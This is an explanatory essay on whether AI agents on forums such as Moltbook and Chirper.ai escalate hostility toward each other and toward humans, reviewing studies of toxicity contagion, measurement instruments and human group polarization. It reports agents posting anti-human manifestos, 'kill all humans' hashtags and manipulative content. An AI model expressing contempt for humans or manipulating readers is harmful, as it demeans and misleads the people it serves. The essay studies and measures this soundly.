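# Escalation, group polarization and us-versus-humans identity in threads written by AI agents

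## Agent threads and what would count as escalation

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, tools such as a browser or a command line, and often a memory that persists between sessions. Since 2023, a few websites have let agents publish posts and reply to one another, much as people do on Reddit or X. Much of what they write is about software, philosophy or money. Some posts are about humans, and some of those are unfriendly, ranging from complaints about a particular user to the occasional manifesto against humanity. A thread of unfriendly posts can give the impression that the agents are making each other more hostile. Testing this requires first defining what would count as an increase in hostility and whom the hostility is directed at.

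### How an agent writes a reply

A language model continues text. It retains nothing between calls, so a reply can depend only on the model's training and the context, which is the text the program sends with each request.

Most agents on Moltbook, the best known of these sites, run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. *System prompt*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that OpenClaw assembles an agent's context anew for every run. General instructions come first, then a few plain text files from the agent's workspace. SOUL.md holds the persona the owner gives the agent, and MEMORY.md holds a long-term summary of the agent's notes. By default, the program cuts off each file after 12,000 characters and all of them together after 60,000. Agents can also edit these files, including their own persona, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab at Northeastern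 University, which keeps several such agents.

Agents read threads through a tool. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that an agent joins the site when its owner sends it a link to an instruction file with commands for registering, fetching posts and adding comments. The file also includes an instruction to add a periodic task, which is to visit Moltbook if at least four hours have passed since the last visit. OpenClaw goes through the agent's list of periodic tasks at every heartbeat, a timed wake-up that needs no human. The agent then requests some posts, the program adds the returned text to the context, and the model continues from there. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model's output at each step is either text or a request for another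 tool, and publishing a comment is one such request. Before the session ends, the agent may write a line about the visit into its memory, and that line can be back in the context next time.

A hostile comment may be a reaction to the posts above it, but it may also come from the agent's persona, its memory, a recent instruction from its owner, or habits the model picked up in training. Someone reading the thread sees only the posts, and can't be sure the agent read all of them. An agent that fetched only the opening post cannot have reacted to the comments underneath.

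### Moltbook and Chirper.ai

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum on which agents post and humans may only watch. Agents publish posts, comment, reply to comments and vote. Topical communities are called submolts. One of them, m/todayilearned, collects practical tips. *Best Of Moltbook*, an early tour of the site by Astral Codex Ten, picks out a post from another, m/agentlegaladvice, that at least looks adversarial towards the agent's user. The site grew very quickly. Its front page showed 32,912 agents when Willison wrote about it on 30 January, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents as of 12 February.

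Chirper.ai, an older site, went online in April 2023 as an imitation of X. By mid-2023 it had over 45,000 accounts, all running on ChatGPT, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). A person creates an account by writing a short self-description, called the backstory. The software then repeatedly prompts the agent to choose from a menu of actions: post, search, like or dislike a post, reply, or follow or unfollow someone. Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers a period when the site mainly used Claude 3.7, describes this memory as a light summary of whether the agent's earlier encounters with another account were broadly positive or negative. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) has the largest record, with 7 million English posts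 by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. The models behind those posts are now several generations old, but the record covers a full year of contact, which studies of Moltbook's first weeks cannot.

### Four claims and two targets

The word "escalation" runs together at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest is that hostile posts get more views, likes and comments. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy found that agents with at least one toxic post drew somewhat more engagement than agents with none, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also compared posts by the same agent. About 80% of the agents with toxic posts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. Even when a hostile post does get attention, the replies may well be jokes and objections.

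Contagion means that a hostile post makes the replies to it more likely to be hostile than they would have been under a neutral post. Agents may instead answer negative posts mostly with neutral ones, in which case the replies neutralise the hostility, however many comments the thread collects.

Group polarization, a term from social psychology, means that discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. For example, if the stances of ten agents towards humans, on a scale from −1 to +1, average −0.3 before a discussion and −0.6 after it, the group has polarized. The same word also describes a population that splits into two opposed camps, and Hashemi and Macy use it in this sense when they ask whether Chirper.ai is polarized about humans. They had a language model mark every post about humans as positive, negative or neutral, averaged the marks for each agent, and found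 two clusters near the ends of the scale. This shows a division into camps, but it doesn't show that discussion moved anybody, since the agents may have started out that way. There is some reason to think that many did, because a classifier given only an agent's backstory predicted whether the agent leaned for or against humans with an F1 score of 80 out of 100 (a measure lowered by both misses and false alarms). Adding the posts and opinions of the accounts around the agent raised the score to 83.

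The most ambitious claim is that agents come to see themselves as a "we", and that this shared identity produces contempt for everyone outside the group. Agents could show in-group favouritism (treating other agents better than humans) without out-group derogation (demeaning humans). Contempt also differs from a grievance, which is a complaint about a particular act whose damage the user can still repair, for example by restoring a deleted file. Contempt is a judgement that the target is inferior or worthless whatever it does next, and psychologists treat it as a different emotion from anger.

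Each of the four claims has two versions, because the hostility can be directed at other agents or at humans. The same instrument may give the same score to an agent that calls another agent's code garbage and to one that calls humanity garbage. Posts about humans can also be mixed in tone. On Chirper.ai, Hashemi and Macy measured less joy in such posts than in posts overall (down 25.5%) and slightly more anger (up 5%), but also more optimism (up 12.5%). Most forum measures record only the tone of a text, or hostility between agents, so a rise in them is little evidence of growing hostility toward humans.

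### An invented thread

Suppose a user deletes an agent's notes and the agent posts about it. The invented thread below has two versions of five posts each. Each post is scored from 0 to 3: 0 for a neutral post, 1 for a complaint about what this user did, 2 for hostility towards this user as a person or towards users in general, and 3 for contempt for humans as such. Any score above 0 counts as hostile, which is a broad but common use of the word.

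| Post | Version A | Score | Version B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complains that the user deleted its notes without warning | 1 | Complains that the user deleted its notes without warning | 1 |
| 2 | Explains how to keep a second copy | 0 | Agrees that the deletion was careless | 1 |
| 3 | Objects that the user should have asked first | 1 | Explains how to keep a second copy | 0 |
| 4 | Finds the deletion unfair | 1 | Recommends a back-up tool | 0 |
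| 5 | Thinks the user owes the agent an apology | 1 | Declares humans an inferior kind that deserves no help | 3 |

The first two posts are the early part of each thread, and the last three are the late part. In version A, the share of hostile posts rises from one in two to three in three, but no post is harsher than the opening one. In version B, the share falls from two in two to one in three, while the strength of the hostile posts rises from 1 to 3. If escalation means a rise in strength, only version B escalates. Average strength across all posts gives the wrong result in both cases by this definition, because it doubles from 0.5 to 1 in version A and stays at 1 in version B.

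Even version B does not show that anyone influenced anyone. Perhaps the fifth agent was given a persona that despises humans and would have written the same thing under a post about the weather. To find out, a researcher would have to rerun that agent with the same persona and memory under a thread with a neutral opening, and compare the results. This would take several runs, because a model's output varies. Such a rerun is feasible with agents, though not with people, but it requires an experiment because a forum keeps only the thread that happened.

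### What the measuring instruments miss

Researchers use software to score collections of a hundred thousand posts, which are too large to score by hand. A sentiment classifier sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative. Li and colleagues applied one to Moltbook posts from about the first five days, along with a second model that picks one of six basic emotions or none, and found the writing predominantly neutral. Neutral sentiment doesn't rule out hostility, though. A calm statement that humans have outlived their usefulness can be classified as neutral, while an agent's lament over its lost notes is classified as negative although it attacks nobody.

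Toxicity scores come closer to measuring hostility. Hashemi and Macy used Google's Perspective, a service that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as toxic. By this standard, 31% of the Chirper.ai agents posted something toxic at least once. Such a score detects open abuse, but it tends to miss polite contempt, may count friendly swearing as toxic, and doesn't show who the target is. It took a separate topic analysis to find that "kill all humans" was the main hashtag in a major theme among the toxic posts.

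A keyword count does fix the target, at a price. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted a Moltbook text as anti-human if it contained one of a few expressions, among them "humans are", "obsolete" and "superior to humans". A remark that humans are kind would qualify, and so would a warning about an obsolete software library. On the other side, the same study came across 118 identical posts with the line "AI Agents United - No more humans", and none of the listed expressions occurs in that line. (The posts were karma-begging spam, so it is unclear whether one would want to count them at all.)

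The most flexible instrument is the LLM judge, a language model that labels texts according to written instructions. It can record both the target and the strength of hostility, but only if its categories distinguish them. The three-way labels for Chirper.ai posts about humans, for example, give −1 to both a grievance and a call for extermination. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a model to sort 228,684 Moltbook posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious. The toxic class, 3.7% of posts, covers harassment and demeaning language against anyone. Anti-human rhetoric was counted in the manipulative class, 12.88% of posts, along with love-bombing, fear appeals and demands for obedience, so neither figure measures how common contempt for humans is. Human experts who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative ones.

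### Who wrote the posts

The assumption that agents wrote these threads is doubtful for Moltbook. Astral Codex Ten supposes that prompting ranged from owners letting their agents post whatever they wanted to owners supplying the text word for word, though the comments came too fast for people to have written all of them. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and that anybody with an agent's access key could post under its name. According to Li, Wiz also found some 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. 10a Labs points out that even where no one interfered later, a human wrote the files that define what the agent believes and how it talks.

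Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person who prompts it by hand disrupts that pattern. For each author with five or more posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classed authors with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this test, 15.3% of the authors were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The test covers only 9,838 of 55,932 authors because the others posted too little. The results are also sensitive to how the test is set up. A version that Li released five days earlier, with a lower threshold for inclusion and a shorter period, put the autonomous share at 26.5%.

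This matters most for the anti-human posts. The first one in the data came from an author in the middle band, so timing doesn't show whether a human was behind it. Li relies instead on an outage around the start of February, after which every agent needed a new login. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% after it, and Li concludes that it had depended on human effort. That may be right, but the drop has other possible causes. Casual social posting in general fell by about 60% over the same break, and anti-human banter could have fallen with it. Li attributes a fourfold fall in the phrase "my human" to a disruption of the site's topic suggestions. It is also unclear whether humans or agents came back first. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors in the first six hours had irregular timing, but says elsewhere that the heartbeat-driven agents resumed before the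 humans.

According to Li, 97.1% of the anti-human content was in top-level posts, which are not replies to anyone. If so, very little of it can have come from agents outdoing each other in replies. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because Li collected all the posts but only 11.6% of the comments.

Li acknowledges that there are no labeled cases to check the timing method against. An agent may also skip a heartbeat because it finds nothing to answer, which makes its timing look human. The opposite error is worse for the question of hostility. If an owner writes "you despise humans" into SOUL.md and never touches the agent again, the agent will post on schedule, and the method will classify its contempt as autonomous.

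## How a hostile post changes the replies to it

An agent that fetches a hostile post on Moltbook receives it as text in its context, no matter who wrote it, and that text may affect what the agent writes next. Some researchers look for this effect in small simulated forums, where they can swap a hostile message for a neutral one and compare what follows. Others compare the comments under hostile and calm posts on a real forum. Simulations are better at separating influence from coincidence, but only records from real forums show how often agents answer hostility with hostility outside an experiment.

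### Imitation and politeness

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. In that text, insults tend to follow insults and polite questions tend to get polite answers, so the model learns to continue a text in the same register. Developers then train it to be polite by rewarding answers that raters (people or other models) find helpful and courteous, and penalising abusive ones. This gives the model a friendly, fairly even default tone. When an agent's context contains an insult, the first stage of training makes another insult more likely, while the later stage makes a calm answer more likely. Which effect is stronger depends on the model and the rest of the context.

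In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models, now fairly old, reply to the same tweets as 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. One version of the prompt described the user only by a political leaning between −1 and 1. The other contained the user's username, biography and 30 of their tweets. Both versions included the conversation so far. With only the political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies, while about 5% of the users' own replies were toxic. With the 30 tweets in the prompt, toxic replies became more common, and Google's models wrote more of them than the users had.

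The models also tended to write more toxic replies than the person they were imitating would. Nudo and colleagues ranked each generated reply by toxicity among the 30 tweets in its prompt. If a model reproduced the person's usual tone, its replies would rank in the middle on average. Most models' replies ranked higher, and Google's models had a sharp peak at the very top, where a reply is at least as toxic as the most toxic of the 30 tweets.

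Both prompts contained the thread, so the added hostility came from the voice the agent had to imitate, not from the post it was answering. On Moltbook, an agent's persona file and its notes on its own past posts play much the same role in the context as those tweets. An agent whose notes include its own insults may therefore turn hostile more easily than one that only reads someone else's. The experiment did not vary how hostile the thread was, so it doesn't show how much a hostile post adds.

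Agents' default politeness seems to show mainly in their replies. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated copy of a technology forum on Voat, a site that resembled Reddit. Each agent had a persona and an assigned tendency to use toxic language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' opening posts had a mean toxicity of 0.116, nearly four times the 0.031 of real opening posts on Voat. The agents' comments averaged 0.161, less than real comments on Voat. Comments were more toxic than posts in both places, but the increase was much larger among the real users. The agents' toxicity also depended on how the experimenters wrote their personas.

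An agent's persona can determine which emotion a provocation triggers. In a crowd simulation described in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026), agents receive a description of their neighbours' faces, gestures and shouts every few seconds, and a language model updates their emotional state. The program has no rule for passing emotions between agents, yet alarm spreads through the crowd. Anger spreads only if somebody provokes the crowd and its members have disagreeable personalities. An ordinary crowd reacts to the same provocation with fear. The results changed with the underlying model, and they may not carry over to forums because these agents have bodies and an explicit emotional state. Still, a hostile post could plausibly draw insults from one set of personas and advice from another.

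### Planting a hostile message

The cleanest test of contagion in a thread is in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Each simulated thread opens with a human-written post, and one agent responds first. The researchers run the thread twice, instructing the first responder to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. All the later agents receive the same neutral prompt, which only describes an engaged user, and everything else is the same. They then score every message for toxicity, leave out the first responder's messages, and subtract the constructive run's average from the hostile run's.

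The comparison leaves out the first responder because its insults would make the hostile thread look more toxic even if no other agent reacted to them. Across 200 pairs of threads, the later agents were more toxic in the hostile version. This is contagion in the strict sense, since the later agents had no hostile instructions and differed between versions only in what they had read.

Open toxicity spread mainly when agents saw the whole transcript. It also spread, though less strongly, among agents that saw only a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering. A summary of a heated discussion might mention strong disagreement without repeating any insults, so a toxicity classifier would rate it harmless. Agents that received such summaries still wrote more toxic messages than agents whose summaries came from a constructive thread. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a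 small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models may react less or more.

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) reports a simulation in which more toxic messages tended to get more toxic replies. The rank correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Toxic agents choosing to talk to each other could explain this, so the researchers separated the five most toxic agents and the least toxic one from the rest and let them talk among themselves. The agents, including the least toxic one, became significantly more toxic than they had been among the full population.

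Both simulations show that hostility can spread from one agent to another. But they supplied plenty of hostility and made sure that some agent read it. On a real forum, there may be less hostility, and other agents may not read it.

### Insults between agents on Moltbook

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten public datasets into a record of Moltbook's first month, covering 148,335 agents, about a million posts and 3.2 million comments. An LLM judge read the texts one at a time and labelled them "conflictual" if they contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language directed at someone else. Disagreement alone did not count.

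Under conflictual posts, 13.7% of the comments were conflictual, almost four times the 3.6% under calm posts. Similarly, 25.9% of the comments that followed a conflictual first comment were conflictual, compared with 11.1% after a calm one. Early conflict in a thread is therefore associated with more conflict later, although in all four cases most comments were not conflictual.

The agents rarely kept a quarrel going, though. Most conflictual comments received no reply, and the replies that did arrive were mostly neutral and rarely conflictual. Feng and colleagues applied the same judge to Reddit and found conflict about as common in posts as on Moltbook, but much more common in comments. Apparently, people on Reddit get more quarrelsome once a discussion starts, unlike agents on Moltbook.

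Of the comments under calm posts, 3.6% are conflictual, compared with 11.1% of those after calm first comments. Conflict may therefore rise with depth even when nobody starts it, but the difference could have other causes. Perhaps only the livelier threads have a second round of comments, or the judge makes more mistakes on replies than on comments that address nobody.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared LLM judges with human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites and found that all seven judges in the study over-flagged "you". For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article as toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when the same sentence used "they". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Comments deep in a thread address someone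 more often than those at the top, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth. The human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The judge used on Moltbook was not in the study, but it was instructed to look for language directed at someone else, which could well encourage the same mistake.

The comparison between calm and hostile posts is more reliable. By the human labels, a reply to a toxic news comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. Haiku's labels gave a ratio of 1.80, so they understated a contagion effect that the human labels also show. Labelling each text without its context may understate the effect too. For some of the replies, Yue and Vance also had labels from raters who could see the comment above, and with these the ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36, presumably because sarcasm and other veiled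 hostility are easier to recognise in context. Moltbook's ratios of 3.8 and 2.3 are roughly similar to those for people on news sites, but the labels differ too much for a more precise comparison.

### Negative posts and their replies

Tone is a looser measure than conflict, but the data on it cover a longer period. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben Chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) uses 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments from 27 January to 6 May 2026. A sentiment classifier labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive, and matched human labels on 84% of a test set of 300 texts. The researchers then paired each comment with the post or comment it answered. The table shows the tone of the replies to negative, neutral and positive texts.

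| Text that the reply answers | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

The most common reply to a negative text is neutral, and Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude from this that agents neutralise negativity. But neutral replies are slightly more common under neutral texts, and they would be just as common under negative texts if agents didn't read what they replied to. When the researchers shuffled the labels of all replies at random, 53.7% of the replies under negative texts were neutral, practically the same share as in the real data.

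A negative text shifts the balance among non-neutral replies from positive to negative. In the real data, 29.7% of the replies to negative texts are negative and 17.0% are positive, compared with 19.6% and 26.7% in the shuffled data. So about ten in a hundred replies are negative when chance would have made them positive. A negative post makes negative replies more likely (contagion), but most replies are still neutral (neutralisation). The classifier's errors probably hide part of the contagion, since random mislabelling makes any two groups of replies look more alike.

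Some of the effect comes from the most active 10% of agents. Without them, the share of replies to negative texts that were also negative fell from 29.7% to 23.5%. It is unclear whether these agents are more prone to negative replies in general or repeat themselves in places where others are already complaining.

Negative posts also received more comments, 1.54 on average against 0.43 for neutral posts, a ratio of 3.6. This differs from Chirper.ai, where most agents with toxic posts got slightly more engagement on their other posts. But spam probably inflated the Moltbook ratio. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of the posts in Moltbook's first month were entries in a token-trading scheme, each with a line of machine-readable code. A sentiment classifier would most likely label these entries neutral, and they give agents little to reply to. So many posts without replies would lower the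 average for neutral posts even if agents had no preference for negative ones.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues also tested whether negative posts one day make the next day's comments more negative. The average tone of a day's posts correlated at 0.55 with the tone of the same day's comments and at 0.54 with that of the next day's. Delayed influence should have made the next-day correlation higher, but a permutation test found no sign of this. The test is not very sensitive, though, because the tone on Moltbook changes so slowly that the two correlations would be close whether or not posts affect the next day's comments. On the most negative tenth of days, posts averaged −0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three days later they still averaged −0.071, well below the overall mean of 0.011.

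### Two calculations

The table allows a rough forecast of what happens further down a thread. Suppose that the tone of a reply depends only on the tone of the text it answers, and that the same percentages apply at every level. A direct reply to a negative post is then negative with a probability of 0.297. The reply to that reply can be negative after a negative, a neutral or a positive text, so its probability is a sum of three products:

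0.297 × 0.297 + 0.534 × 0.174 + 0.170 × 0.113 ≈ 0.20

After a negative opening post, the share of negative replies falls from 30% to 20%, and two more steps of the same calculation each give about 18%. After a positive opening post, the share rises from 11% to 16% to 17%, approaching the same level. The tone of the opening post has almost no influence after three or four replies.

The actual record is close to this forecast. Of the comments directly on a post, 19.6% were negative, compared with 19.9% of replies to comments, so negativity barely changed with depth. Ben Chaabane and colleagues write that reply chains become more neutral as they get deeper. The neutral share did rise, from 52.8% to 60.9%, but this was because the positive share fell from 27.7% to 19.2%.

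Percentages ignore how many replies there are. Even if only 30% of the replies to a negative text are negative, negativity could grow if every such text attracted ten replies. Epidemiologists treat infections the same way, by counting how many new cases each case causes. If a negative text produces more than one negative reply on average, negativity sustains itself. With fewer than one, it dies out. For a negative post, the figures above give

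1.54 × 0.297 ≈ 0.46

negative comments, which is less than half of what growth would require.

The true figure for direct replies is probably even lower, because the averages seem to include replies to comments. The totals behind them add up to nearly all the comments in the data. After the first step, the chain depends on replies to comments, which are few. The 1.48 million comments received 189,441 replies, or about 0.13 each, so a negative comment would lead to 0.13 × 0.297 ≈ 0.04 further negative replies. Even if negative comments attracted 3.6 times as many replies as the average comment, the result would be only 0.14. A chain would sustain itself only if negative comments averaged more than three replies each.

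Both calculations rest on assumptions that are certainly too simple. The most doubtful is that an agent reacts only to the text directly above its own. An agent may have the entire thread in its context, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of the open toxicity spread through the full transcript. Ten hostile comments might have a stronger effect than one, but the table cannot show this. The table also pools comments on posts with replies to comments. Comments on posts make up 87% of the pairs, so agents could respond quite differently to comments without changing the table much.

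The calculations make it unlikely that ordinary threads on Moltbook escalate by themselves, but because they describe averages, they do not rule out exceptions. A few agents whose instructions make them answer every insult with a worse one could keep a feud going for weeks, even while negativity in the average thread died out after a reply or two.

### Threads with little conversation

The figure of 0.13 replies per comment already suggests that Moltbook has few real discussions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the matter with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads that had any comments, no comment ever received a reply. Only 0.5% of the threads had three levels or more. The median thread had two different commenters, and 91.4% of the authors never commented in their own threads.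 (The flat share is probably a little too high, because the collection missed some nested comments.)

A thread can escalate only if agents come back to respond to the replies they get. In the invented thread of the previous section, a complaint turned into contempt within five posts, but on Moltbook five successive comments would often be five separate answers to the opening post. An author who never returns to the thread can't take offence at an insult in the comments.

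It is also doubtful how much the commenters respond to what they read. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds. A classifier for argumentative relations labelled 64.6% of the comments as neither supporting, contradicting nor rephrasing the text above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured how many of the different words in a post and its comment appear in both, and give 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Either figure would be low, though a short comment on a long post will score low on this measure even when it is relevant.

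The classifier counted only 0.01% of the relations as conflicts, which is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' finding that 3.6% of comments were insulting even under calm posts. Insults and contradictions are different, but agents probably don't insult each other hundreds of times as often as they disagree. It is more likely that the classifier misses disagreement or that the LLM judge labels too many comments as insults.

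The agents' instructions explain some of the missing conversation. Until a redesign around 1 March, the checklist that agents fetched from Moltbook did not include checking for replies to their own posts. The new version made this the top priority. The change had no immediate effect: authors took part in 12.7% of their own threads in the four days of data after it, compared with 13.1% before. Still, the 0.04 replies per comment calculated above reflects Moltbook's design as much as the agents on it, because the figure would rise if the site succeeded in sending agents back to their own threads.

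Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared the toxicity of comments with that of the posts above them. Humans had labelled some of the texts, and each remaining text was given the label of the labelled examples closest to it in meaning. Of the comments labelled toxic, 29.8% were under a post that was also labelled toxic. They infer that commenters are often already hostile and write toxic comments under posts that are safe or merely edgy. This is plausible for many of the comments, but the other 70% also include comments under posts labelled manipulative or malicious, which are not harmless.

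Although most toxic comments appeared elsewhere, the 29.8% that appeared under toxic posts is several times the share expected by chance. Only 3.1% of all texts were toxic, so if toxic comments had landed under posts at random, roughly 3% of them would have been under toxic posts, or somewhat more if toxic posts attract more comments.

### Shared topics

None of these forum figures proves that a hostile post caused the hostile comments under it, because the topic may have made both hostile.

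Suppose a forum has two submolts of equal size, one for lost data and one for greetings. Half of all posts and comments in the first are negative, because losing data is unpleasant, and none in the second are. Suppose also that no agent reads anything before it writes. Half of the comments under negative posts are then negative, because all those posts are in the submolt for lost data. Only one in six of the comments under the other posts is negative, because most of those posts are greetings. The share of negative comments is therefore three times as high under negative posts, even though no post influenced any comment.

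Random shuffling does not separate the effect of the post from the effect of its topic. Ben Chaabane and colleagues redistributed the replies over the entire site, which separated comments from their topics as well as from the posts above them. The ten-point difference from the shuffled data may come from either change. A better test would exchange comments only between posts on the same subject. If the difference persisted, topic, at least as the researchers had defined it, could no longer explain it.

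The data from Zerhoudi and colleagues permit a rough estimate of how much topic can explain. They sorted texts into nine topics, and toxicity varied widely between them: 35.6% of the texts about politics were toxic, 5.4% of those with philosophical and similar viewpoints, and 0.5% of those about technology. Assume that each comment has the same topic as its post and is toxic at the usual rate for that topic, no matter how toxic the post is. Weighted by the size of the topics, this would place about 6% of toxic comments under toxic posts. The observed figure is 29.8%, so topics this broad account for only a small part of the match. (Politics has a high rate but makes up just 0.3% of the texts.)

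The rest may not be contagion. A broad topic such as viewpoints includes both calm reflections and bitter disputes, and two texts about the same dispute tend to have a similar tone. The method also assigns labels by similarity of meaning, so a comment that quotes or paraphrases a toxic post may get the same label as the post. Still, the simulations show that hostile text can make agents more hostile, so contagion probably does occur on Moltbook, but less than the raw comparisons suggest.

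Hostility can spread between agents without the hostile ones forming separate groups. Hashemi and Macy found that toxic agents on Chirper.ai clustered together less than toxic people do in a comparable network of human users.

### Negative replies and contempt for humans

Most of what these studies measured has little to do with humans. The sentiment classifier records an unpleasant tone, whatever the subject. Feng and colleagues used a judge to detect insults directed at someone, which they interpret as antagonism towards another agent. A general remark that humans are an inferior species might not count, because it attacks nobody in the thread.

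In some cases these measures would even be misleading. Suppose a manifesto against humanity gets two comments. One calls the manifesto garbage and its author an embarrassment. The other calmly agrees and adds that humans will soon be of no further use. The measures would treat the first comment as a sign that hostility is spreading, because it is negative and conflictual, even though it defends humans. The second could be classed as neutral and so count as evidence that agents neutralise hostility.

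Grievances can mislead too. Suppose one agent laments its deleted notes and another replies that the deletion was careless. This may well be contagion, since a negative post drew a negative reply, but even thousands of such exchanges would not amount to contempt.

Zerhoudi and colleagues come closest with their manipulative category, which includes anti-human rhetoric. The category covers 17.3% of all texts, and 38.9% of the manipulative comments were under manipulative posts, about twice the share expected by chance. But the category also includes other kinds of manipulation, as does the 10a Labs class of the same name, and the paper does not break it down by depth in the thread. Li's keyword count found nearly all the anti-human content in top-level posts, but it included only a small part of the comments, so it hardly helps either.

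None of these studies measures contempt for humans at different depths in a thread, and such a study may not exist yet. The forum studies also don't measure whether hostile comments get harsher, because their yes-or-no label for conflict is the same for a mild put-down and a death threat. Wang and colleagues' paired runs could be adapted to measure this. The first responder would express contempt for humans in one run and make a neutral remark about them in the other, and a judge would score the later comments for target and strength. An increase in contempt among agents with neutral prompts would be evidence of the kind of escalation that the forum data cannot show.

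## Group polarization in people and its three explanations

Discussion could make a group of agents more hostile if most of them already leaned that way, even if most replies to a hostile post are calm. This expectation comes from more than 300 experiments that psychologists have run with people since 1961, in which discussion usually strengthened whatever view most members already held. It made some groups more prejudiced and others more tolerant, depending largely on which way they leaned at the start.

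### The risky shift

In his MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. His participants advised imaginary people choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one. The psychologist David Myers later wrote a similar dilemma about Helen, who makes a comfortable living writing cheap westerns and has an idea for a serious novel. Participants mark the lowest chance of success at which she should write it, so a mark of 3 in 10 means accepting more risk than a mark of 7 in 10. They answer alone first, then discuss the dilemma in a small group and agree on an answer. To general surprise, Stoner's groups usually accepted more risk than their members had on average when answering alone.

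In *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) used 12 such dilemmas and also asked for private answers after the discussion, to check whether members had changed their minds or only gone along with the group in public. The private answers had become riskier too, and they were still riskier two to six weeks later. People who answered twice without a discussion in between did not shift.

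Researchers first looked for something about groups that encourages risk. One suggestion, recounted in a University of Sussex practical, was that members feel less responsible for a decision they share with others. But some dilemmas made groups more cautious. In one, Roger, a father of two with a secure, badly paid job and no savings, considers selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Before any discussion, most people advise Roger to be careful, and afterward they advise even more caution. Shared responsibility cannot explain both the shift toward risk and the shift toward caution. In both cases, discussion strengthened the advice people already tended to give.

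Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) found the same effect for attitudes that have nothing to do with risk. French students who on average liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him. Their attitude to Americans, already negative, became more negative. Moscovici and Zavalloni called the effect group polarization.

### How the experiments measure it

*Group-Induced Extremization* (Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, 1973) reviews the early experiments, most of which had the same design. Each participant privately rated a statement on a scale, for example from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Participants then discussed the statement in groups, usually of four, until they agreed on one position. Some experiments ended with another private rating, and in those the polarization outlasted the discussion.

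The first rating is essential because people judge poorly how much a discussion has changed their views. When Jessica Keating and colleagues (2013) had like-minded people discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president, the participants underestimated how far they had shifted because they misremembered their earlier views.

The measure is the change in the group's mean, signed by its initial lean:

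polarization = s × (mean after − mean before)

Here s is +1 if the mean before the discussion was positive and −1 if it was negative. The result is positive when the group moves further in the direction it already leaned, and negative when it moves back towards the middle or past it. The table shows results calculated from some of the means that Lamm and colleagues collected. It includes an experiment by Willem Doise (1969), who asked students about their own school, and one by Myers and George Bishop (1970) on racial attitudes.

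| Experiment and topic | Scale | Before | After | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Moscovici and Zavalloni, Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 | 0.48 |
| Doise, the students' own school | −3 to +3 | −0.34 | −0.60 | 0.26 |
| Myers and Bishop, less prejudiced groups | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

These shifts are modest. The largest, 0.48 on a scale spanning six points, makes a mild average dislike of Americans slightly stronger.

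Myers and Bishop's experiment is the most relevant to hostility. They grouped high school students with others who had similar levels of racial prejudice and had them discuss issues such as whether owners may refuse to sell a house to someone because of race. The less prejudiced groups became a little more tolerant, while the prejudiced groups became less tolerant, moving by more than a point to −3.01.

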